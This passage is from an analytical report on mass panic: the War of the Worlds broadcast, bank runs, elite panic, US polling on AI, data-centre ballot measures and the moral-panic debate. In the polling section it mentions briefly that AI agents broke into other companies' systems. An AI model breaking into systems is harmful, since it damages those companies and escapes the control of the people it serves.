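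Cantril also counted people as panicked if they said the play had frightened, disturbed or excited them, which radio dramas often did. Some of the reactions he described, such as warning neighbours and running to rescue relatives, are close to the opposite of flight panic. His researchers checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated people for shock and found it false. Six New York hospitals had no record of any case caused by the broadcast.

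Pooley and Socolow overstate this evidence when they write that "almost nobody was fooled". The Hooper survey measured how many people were listening, and its sample included too few listeners to show much about what they believed. If the audience was only 2 million, a third of Cantril's figure, and 12 per cent gave the story some credence, 240,000 people were at least briefly fooled. A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a book about the broadcast, told Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think", which seems about right.

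The most useful finding of the Princeton study was that some frightened listeners calmed down after "checking up" on the broadcast, for instance by trying another station, while others could not or did not check. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) traces this finding to the researcher Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners within weeks. Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed the radio project, thought it far more interesting than the panic itself. Cantril used Herzog's idea but exaggerated the extent of the panic, and he gave her only a minor credit.

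A Swedish station later came close to repeating this when it broadcast a fictitious news report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. Within an hour other media were describing widespread panic, but a systematic survey found that fewer than 10 per cent of listeners had believed the report at all, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

### Leaving home and avoiding planes

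Ordinary people do sometimes act on fear in large numbers. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later the state's governor, Dick Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, and suggested that everyone within 10 miles stay indoors with the windows closed. The advice to leave covered a few thousand people, but an estimated 144,000 people living within 15 miles left, according to a survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

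Families near Three Mile Island left together by car, often to stay with relatives, which is not flight panic, although ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an account on an engineering history site, calls the evacuees "panic-stricken". The account also reports that most were able to return by 4 April and that the radiation had negligible effects on health. Many evacuees said in the survey that the situation had seemed dangerous and the official information confusing. This was a reasonable view, because experts were disagreeing in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Leaving home for a few days was a modest precaution against a danger that nobody could describe clearly. When officials advise pregnant women to leave and their neighbours to shut the windows, the neighbours may also conclude that nobody should stay.

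Avoiding one danger can expose people to another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of earlier years and estimated in 2004 that there were about 350 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated that there were about 1,500 extra deaths in the twelve months after the attacks.

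Those numbers depend on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, and extra driving may not explain all the extra deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the rise was concentrated in the north-eastern states, and that stress had made people there drive worse. On either explanation, fear killed people without causing visible panic.

### Why a bank run can make sense

A bank run looks like panic, but each person in the queue may be acting rationally. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983. A bank promises depositors their money at any time but lends most of it out for years, so it can keep its promise only if most of them don't ask at once.

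Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000, which will return $8,800 in a year. If it has to sell the loans early, it gets only $4,000 for them. In a normal year, 20 depositors need their money early and take out $100 each, which uses up the cash. The other 80 share the $8,800 and receive $110 each, so anyone who can wait is better off waiting.

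If more than 20 people withdraw, the bank has to sell loans at half price, and those who wait bear the loss.

| Depositors who withdraw early | What each person who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 20 | $110.00 |
| 26 | $101.08 |
| 27 | $99.45 |
| 40 | $73.33 |
| 50 | $44.00 |
| 60 | $0 |

Seven withdrawals beyond the usual 20 are enough to make running better than waiting. If everyone runs, the bank pays the first 60 people in full and the last 40 get nothing. Everyone waiting and everyone running are both stable outcomes, because each depositor does best by doing what the others do. The bank's loans are sound in either case. Unlike someone in an informational cascade, a depositor can be certain that the bank is healthy and still do well to run if others are about to.

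Deposit insurance removes the reason to join a bank run. If the government guarantees every depositor at least $100, waiting never pays less than withdrawing. As long as depositors believe the guarantee, they leave their money in the bank and the government pays nothing.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in California showed how fast a bank run can now happen. According to *AI Content Raises Risks of More Bank Runs* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in March 2023. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion or so the next day, when regulators closed it. Over 90 per cent of its deposits exceeded the limit for federal insurance. The bank had also made real losses on bonds, so its customers had better grounds for leaving than those in the example. Many were technology start-ups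 that shared investors and, within hours, heard the same advice to withdraw. They could move millions from a phone without queuing.

### Elite panic

The belief that the public will panic can itself do damage. The writer Rebecca Solnit popularised the term "elite panic" in her book *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). In an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Elite panic* (2013), she credits the term to the Rutgers University researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess propose that people in authority can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks and call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

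New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the best-known example. Officials repeated rumours of murder and rape among people sheltering in the Superdome stadium, and most of these rumours turned out to be false. The mayor ordered police to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looting. Six days after the storm, officers opened fire on unarmed people at the Danziger Bridge and killed two of them.

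Withholding a warning for fear of panic can do as much harm. In a note added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), the risk-communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard write that officials and experts who knew the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 might be coming decided against a warning because they were afraid of causing panic. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and he later said that he had wanted to avoid panic. His admission is valuable evidence because outsiders usually have to guess at such motives.

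Critics can fairly object that the term "elite panic" assumes bad faith. Solnit says in an interview that elites tend to believe human nature is selfish and "essentially monstrous", and that she sometimes thinks the nature they describe is their own. That is a guess about character that disaster records can't test. Sandman and Lanard describe a more forgivable failure they call "panic panic", in which officials wrongly judge that the public is about to panic, become panicky themselves and make unwise attempts to calm everyone down. Better information might correct officials who are mistaken, but it would do little to change those who care mainly about keeping control.

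The term "elite panic" is also used inconsistently. Some sociologists say a frightened crowd is panicking only if its members stop considering others, yet they apply the word much more freely to a mayor who gives a bad order. It is more useful to define elite panic as harmful action by people who expect the public to panic or who fear losing control, whether or not they mean well. The US order of June 2026 may be an example, but its speed alone would not make it one.

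Mistaken ideas about panic also persist among people who plan for emergencies. *Everyone for themselves*, a study of emergency survivors, notes that psychologists and sociologists have largely rejected the idea of "mass panic", but that it still influences computer models of crowds. Those models affect the design of public spaces and evacuation procedures.

### What an AI shock could set off

Money is what people are most likely to move after an AI shock, because they can move it in seconds and can easily imagine a hacked bank. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a commentator in DT Next's *AI model* advised readers not to keep their cash under the mattress. He pointed out that Australia insures the first A$250,000 of a customer's deposits and that its banks must refund fraudulent transactions when the customer is not at fault.

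An early case has since occurred in South Korea, where an intruder stole personal data from seven financial firms in the autumn. The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that investigators found traces of Artex, an AI tool for testing security, and that officials saw no sign that data directly usable for payments had leaked. The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October.

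That is a fall of 3 per cent in 11 days, compared with about 24 per cent in one day at Silicon Valley Bank. The hacking may not have caused it. Balances that customers can withdraw at any time rise and fall with paydays, bills and share prices, and 30 September was the end of a quarter. Figures for each bank would help show whether the hacking was the cause. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, whereas Woori and NongHyup blocked the intruder, so if fear of hacking caused the withdrawals, Shinhan should have lost a larger share of its deposits than the other two.

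Fake news about a bank could have a similar effect. In a British study that Newsmax describes, researchers showed bank customers AI-generated examples, and a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, while another 27 per cent were "somewhat likely". These figures probably overstate how many would do it, since customers who saw such a story in real life could first ring the bank or ask a friend. Herzog's work suggests that much would depend on whether they could check the story quickly.

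An attack that cut off access to accounts would be harder to contain than a rumour about one bank. Zerkalo.az's *Крупнейшие банки США готовятся к масштабным кибератакам с использованием ИИ*, which relays Axios reporting in Russian, describes how US banks are preparing for AI cyberattacks that disrupt online banking, transfers, cash machines and cards. Deposit insurance protects people when a bank fails, but it does not give them money to spend during an outage. Customers who feared an outage would want to withdraw cash beforehand, and all banks would face those withdrawals at the same time.

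Share sell-offs have already followed AI releases. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent. Its market value dropped by nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, but Nvidia recovered nearly half of the fall the next day. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork assistant do legal and other office work. Software, financial and asset-management companies lost about $285 billion in a sell-off on 3 February, by Bloomberg's count. These investors were worried about profits, and neither fall is evidence of public fear of AI. A sell-off also differs from a bank run, because a company can keep operating when its share price halves, while a bank cannot survive if half its depositors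 leave in a day.

Hoarding would more likely follow an attack on supplies than news about a model. In May 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. As in a bank run, supplies can run out because everyone draws on them at once. If a car uses a tank of fuel in ten days and the average tank is half full, drivers who all fill up on the same day buy five days' worth of fuel, even if nobody drives more than usual.

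An AI-assisted attack on a chemical works or a nuclear plant could cause an evacuation. Officials might have to explain the leak and say whether the attacker still controlled the plant. If they could not, judging by Three Mile Island, many more people would probably leave than officials had advised to, and most would take their families.

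## What the public thinks about powerful AI and what it has done

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the alarm of September 2026. They have acted on that unease mostly by opposing data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models. Jacob Coxon warned of extinction, but fear of it has so far led to much less action.

### Opinion after the September alarm

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. About a quarter were content with the pace, and 8 per cent found it too slow. Democrats (76 per cent) were more likely than Republicans (54 per cent) to call it too fast, but similar shares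 of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

Two weeks later, between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults. Fifty-seven per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, according to ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH carried as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among people under 30, 65 per cent called it bad. The pollsters also asked how likely various harms and benefits were as AI grows.

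| Harm | Call it a high risk | Benefit | See a big chance of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Everyday tasks become easier | 34% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | The US dominates AI technology | 30% |
| People can't make decisions without AI | 62% | People become more productive | 20% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | AI creates many new jobs | 13% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% | | |

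Fewer respondents called extinction a high risk than any other harm on the list, although it is the most dreadful and had dominated the news a month earlier. Respondents evidently did not rank harms by dread alone. Hacking came first, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

These answers come from Americans, and attitudes vary widely between countries. In 2024 Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. 83 per cent said yes in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos recruits online, so its Chinese and Indonesian samples are more urban and better educated than the general population, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

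### Did September change minds?

To show that the alarm changed opinion, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. The most useful repeated questions were last asked before that date, but they show when American opinion turned.

Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. Quinnipiac University asked adults about harm from AI and about jobs. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) compares Quinnipiac's results with the previous year's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked national samples several questions in February and March 2026 and repeated them in the summer. Its report, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), covers 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between 16 June and 19 July.

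| Pollster | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | AI programs are good for America, minus bad | +20 points (July 2025) | +1 point (December 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
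| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose a data centre nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Much of the shift in opinion against AI therefore came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. That announcement and the June order against Anthropic's models both came between Annenberg's two surveys, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years did not change significantly. That share was 39 per cent in the summer, and only opposition to local data centres rose between the surveys.

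Opinion hasn't declined steadily over the longer term either. By December 2025, Napolitan's balance of good over bad had returned to its June 2023 level of +1. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that attitudes cooled after improving for two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

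The only option for the weeks after Coxon's resignation is to compare similar questions from different pollsters. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, almost exactly Annenberg's figure from the summer. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59 per cent of voters said AI development was moving "too quickly", five points below AP-NORC's figure. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that in November 2025, 37 per cent of voters called AI good for society and 50 per cent called it good in day-to-day life. The equivalent figures in the October 2026 poll were 42 and 50 per cent.

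None of this suggests that public opinion changed much in September, although the jump in Wikipedia traffic and book sales shows that people were paying far more attention. The comparisons are too rough to rule out a shift of a few points. They also leave out the belief that Coxon was most likely to have changed, because ABC's report gives no earlier result for the extinction question.

### What the percentages can't show

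Small differences between polls may come from the questions. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent opposed a local data centre, while Annenberg's survey of February and March put opposition at about 49 per cent. Opinion can't have moved 16 points in a few weeks and back again by the summer. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, and Quinnipiac reached people by telephone. The five-point difference between Fox and AP-NORC means very little beside a gap of that size.

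A middle answer can make a similar difference. In Napolitan's December poll, 41 per cent called AI programs good for America, 40 per cent called them bad, and 20 per cent said "neither" or weren't sure. In the ABC poll ten months later, 42 per cent called AI good for society and 57 per cent called it bad, which left almost nobody in between. Comparing only the "bad" figures would suggest a surge of 17 points, even though the "good" figures barely differ. Some people may have moved from doubt to hostility, or they may have had mixed feelings all along and leaned towards "bad" when ABC's pollsters asked them to choose.

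Many Americans who see a high risk of extinction from AI probably don't expect it to happen. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent called extinction a high risk, but only 17 per cent said AI was "extremely bad" for society. So at least 16 per cent of adults, or about half of those who saw a high risk, must have chosen a milder description. People who expected AI to kill everyone would be unlikely to do that. Those who chose a milder description more probably thought the chance was too high for comfort. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is a high risk by any ordinary standard, but survival is still nine times as likely.

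People may also not act on a worrying belief because they see nothing useful to do. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver imagines self-driving trucks running day and night along his motorway and mentions the killer robots in the *Terminator* films. He says he has no way to control any of it.

### Data centres and the Texas pause

A proposed data centre, by contrast, has a specific location and needs permission from local officials. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed local data centres. When people gave reasons in their own words, damage to the environment came up most often (28 per cent), followed by noise and other effects on the quality of life (15 per cent), distrust of AI or its makers (13 per cent) and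 higher utility bills (10 per cent). Most of these complaints would apply equally to other industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters.

Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, and in November it had more data centre measures on the ballot than any other state. Voters approved all 21, many by wide margins. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports 87 per cent support for restrictions in Perry and 80 per cent for a ban on large data centres in Trenton. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Piqua voters banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta.

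Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a tally of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, of which the industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with similar results. These results overstate national opposition, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. But national polls also show clear majorities against local data centres.

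The immediate effect is modest. Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and the state has no general ban, although some national coverage implied it did. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional amendment in 2027 to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group must collect signatures equal to 10 per cent of the votes in the last election for governor. High turnout in November raised that target from 413,387 to about 459,000, and an organiser said the group had collected around 150,000 so far.

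The pressure reached Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that in 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium and beat him.

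Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, so a strict moratorium there would cost the industry a lot. A halt that let permits through cost it much less, but did less for people worried about their water and electricity. Abbott appears to have been responding more to a change in public opinion than to new facts about data centres.

### AI in the midterm elections

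The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Many voters said data centres mattered to their vote, but few named AI and data centres as the most important issue. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue. Gallup found them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

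The two sets of results are compatible. Voters asked about data centres can truthfully say that they matter a lot and still put the cost of living first when they have to choose. Data centres also became part of the cost-of-living debate, because many people blamed them for higher electricity bills.

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat whose advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers", won the Ohio Senate race by 50 per cent to 45.1, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If one voter in a hundred had switched to Brown purely because of data centres, that would account for about two points of his 4.9-point lead. Data centres could have decided the race only if they mattered more in Ohio than nationally, or if they tipped voters who also had other reasons to switch. Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University,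 warned against drawing a direct link between data centres and the result.

The August survey offers some evidence of an effect. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. A link between opposition and voting intention remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who had already turned against the Republicans may then have adopted the Democrats' view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republicans.

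Campaign money doesn't settle the question either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two political funding groups. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future did better partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, so their results are weak evidence of what voters in November thought of AI.

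### Protest and violence

Street protests have been small by comparison. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in October, a small group stood outside City Hall with signs. A year earlier, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Both protests drew far fewer people than voted on data centres in a single Ohio town.

The most serious known attack came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 4 a.m., setting a gate alight. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), he then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and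 kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction".

He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, as WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports, and the judge ordered an evaluation. In July, another judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

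The attack came five months before Coxon's warning, so the September alarm can't have caused it. Two years before the attack, the suspect had been active on an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* reports that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also criticizes the industry, condemned the violence. If the October poll is right, roughly 90 million American adults call extinction a high risk. Even one violent believer can kill someone, but nearly all of these adults have harmed nobody, so the belief is a very poor predictor of violence.

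### Why people use what they distrust

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinions of it worsened. OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users worldwide doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October, the same year the goodwill in Napolitan's polls disappeared. Young adults, the most hostile age group in the October poll, have also led in adopting AI.

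This is consistent, because people can use a product without approving of its effects on everyone else. A student who stops using a chatbot loses its help with coursework and makes no measurable difference to the job market. That student might still vote for rules that bind everybody, much as a commuter can drive to work and support limits on exhaust fumes. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent called AI good for them personally, while 42 per cent called it good for society.

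People also want a say in how AI is used. Quinnipiac asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent wanted to rely on AI alone, 14 per cent wanted only a human, and 81 per cent wanted both. The pollster took this as a sign of distrust, but it also suggests that most people would accept AI reading scans alongside a human.

### Panic or politics?

In this record, people signed petitions, voted, removed a few officials by legal means and went on using chatbots. None of this resembles flight panic, but signs of a moral panic are easier to find. The campaigns had villains, and both parties thought attacking them would win votes. Baurichter, one of Conserve Ohio's organisers, went well beyond protecting Ohio's water supply when he told WVXU that he did not want "one single shovel full of dirt" moved for a data centre anywhere in the world again.

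But a town can judge whether opposition to a data centre is out of proportion, because most opponents mention harms that the town can check. In myMotherLode's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, the energy engineer Fengqi You calls data centres' use of water for cooling "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". If he is right, a ban may be excessive where water and spare power are plentiful but reasonable in a dry place. Towns that pass bans also give up tax revenue and construction work. The local votes of 2026 are best described as ordinary political opposition, some of it probably mistaken.

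Fear of extinction is harder to classify because few people have acted on it. Some of the people who fear it may have voted against data centres because they had no other way to slow AI down. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres represent a wider fear of being replaced. The 13 per cent who mentioned distrust of AI in August give his view some support, but more than twice as many were worried about the environment.

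## Is fear of AI another technology panic?

People who think the public worries too much about AI often argue that people have feared new technologies for centuries, that those fears proved exaggerated, and that AI is much like earlier technologies. They conclude that governments and the public should discount the fear this time. The first claim is undisputed, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

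### The argument from past scares

Some old alarms about popular culture seem funny now. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, collect nineteenth-century newspaper stories that blamed novels for murders and suicides, and cite a Heidelberg physician who in 1927 blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Radio drama, which many parents today would be glad for their children to listen to, also caused alarm. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema.

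Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. A society becomes worried about a new technology, usually because of its effects on children. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them credit, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because no theory carries over from the previous technology. Before they finish, people begin to worry about something newer, and the cycle restarts. Researchers asked nearly the same questions about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media.

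Grady and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, give a similar account but blame more groups. In their account, fear is low while only inventors and specialists know about a technology. It rises as campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat one another's claims, and falls once ordinary people use the technology and like it. They conclude that policymakers should put on hold any rules aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) until the hysteria has passed.

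*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a more cautious version of this argument. It cites research on "privacy panic cycles", which accompanied early portable cameras and, much later, drones and wearable devices. It argues that there would be precedent for some current concerns about AI fading in the same way. It adds that some genuine problems with AI are not new. For example, blackmail with a faked video is wrong for the same reasons as any other blackmail.

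The argument is strongest as a point about evidence. If people fear nearly every new technology, whether or not it is dangerous, their fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. That pattern doesn't show that AI is safe either. Someone who accepts the argument should study the technology rather than the public mood, but Grady and Castro treat the mood as a reason to relax.

### Five tests for a moral panic

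Most such arguments draw partly on the work of the sociologist Stanley Cohen, whose *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) made the term "moral panic" famous. Cohen studied the British reaction to mods and rockers, two groups of young people who fought at seaside resorts in 1964. He thought their fights were much like the brawls that had gone on for years. But newspapers presented them as a threat to society, bishops and politicians condemned them, and experts proposed cures. Cohen called the supposed culprits in a moral panic "folk devils".

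In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea of moral panic into five criteria. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) lists them as concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

AI easily meets the criterion of concern, since most Americans think the technology is developing too fast.

Hostility requires someone to blame, and the campaigns against data centres had many targets. Jacob Coxon also accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. But folk devils, the people blamed in a panic, are usually outsiders with little power, such as teenagers or drug users. Garland lists the presence of such a group among the conditions that help a panic develop. AI companies are rich and have lobbyists to defend them. Anger at large companies is also common in ordinary politics, so fear of AI meets this criterion only in part.

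Consensus requires a good part of society, though not all of it, to agree that the threat is real and that the culprits are causing it. Whether AI meets this criterion depends on which fear is being considered. Americans in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, which is probably enough agreement to meet it. They don't agree about extinction, which only a third of adults called a high risk in October.

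Volatility means that alarm rises suddenly and can fade just as fast. Public attention to AI did rise suddenly in September 2026, but opinion had been growing more negative for at least a year and seems to have changed little that month.

Garland thinks the list omits two features of moral panics that mattered to Cohen: soul-searching about a way of life, and a belief that the immediate problem is a symptom of something larger. Some fears about AI fit this description well, such as the fear that people will no longer be able to make decisions for themselves. But people can fear that hackers will use AI to break into a bank without seeing this as a symptom of anything larger.

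That leaves the question of whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger, which the charge of moral panic mostly depends on. Even if the fear were shown to be a moral panic, the danger could still be real. Garland observes that the problem behind a panic may turn out to be serious, trivial or non-existent, and he considers street robbery much more serious than mods and rockers.

### Can anyone measure disproportion?

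In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that researchers who called a reaction disproportionate had no standard for a proportionate one. He was writing about a scare over mugging in 1970s Britain. Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders made a similar objection in 2002 about American alarm over LSD in the 1960s.

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replies that the critics contradict themselves. They say that nobody can compare the size of a fear with the size of a threat, but they also call the fear of LSD a rational response to a real threat, which is such a comparison. Similarly, a person who holds that nobody can know the risk of extinction from AI can't consistently call the fear of it either hysterical or sensible.

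Goode also argues that researchers can measure disproportion by comparing one harm with another. In the 1960s alcohol was damaging unborn children and making some drinkers hallucinate, but it caused far less outrage than LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater threat than the Vietnam War. The next year *Science* published a weak study linking the drug to chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 received far less attention.

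When direct comparison is difficult, Goode looks for clues. He becomes suspicious when horror stories turn out to be false, when people present rare outcomes as typical, when everyone uses words like "plague" and "terrifying", and when politicians propose to suspend constitutional guarantees. He also watches for campaigners who attach their own causes to the alarm.

These clues are useful for claims about the present, which people can check. Grady and Castro give the example of the campaign group Access Now, which claimed that Microsoft had trained Vall-E, a program that imitates voices, by secretly listening to people's calls on Teams. According to Grady and Castro, the training recordings came from a public collection of audio.

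Goode's tests are much less useful for forecasts. A reporter in 1966 could have counted the LSD users who jumped off buildings, but nobody can count future deaths from AI. Strong language doesn't show that a forecast is exaggerated, since anyone who correctly foresaw a catastrophe would probably call it terrifying. The September alarm also drew on a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face. The tests could show that a particular story about AI is exaggerated, but not that the fear of extinction is, so Waddington's objection still applies to the question people disagree about most.

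### Fears that came true

Lists of technology panics leave out the fears that proved right. They include the old worry about novels because it now looks silly, but hardly anyone thinks of the fear of asbestos as a technology panic.

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, hundreds of thousands of people have died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In 1924 five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey, and newspapers called the product "loony gas". A committee that advised the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and motorists burned leaded petrol for decades, which harmed children's brains. Caution prevented harm in the case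 of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The American reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed its approval in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better evidence of safety. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies.

The kind of technology also affects the list. Grady and Castro draw their detailed examples from printed books, recorded sound and film, and Orben writes mainly about media and children. A bad novel can't harm a town the way a chemical leak can. Worries that chatbots make students lazy belong with the worries about novels and radio. AI used to attack computer systems is more like an industrial hazard, because one company's product can hurt people who never chose to use it.

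People often stop worrying about a technology without learning whether they were right, which also weakens the claim that past fears proved exaggerated. Orben finds that in earlier debates about media, attention moved to something newer before evidence had settled the question. Concern about leaded petrol also faded in the late 1920s, although the lead was still toxic.

*What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less inclined to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. This helps explain why each generation fears the wrong things, but it also means later generations may be too comfortable with the technologies they inherit. The pattern doesn't fit AI very well, since young people use it most but were also the age group most hostile to it in October.

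Some supposedly groundless fears came true for particular people. Grady and Castro call the fear that recordings would take musicians' jobs unfounded, because live music survived. But thousands of American musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films gained sound in the late 1920s, and a later boom in concerts did not help them at the time.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

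A fairer test would take the cases that critics regard as false alarms and check how many really were. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of hazards where authorities had ignored early warnings. The editors had also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

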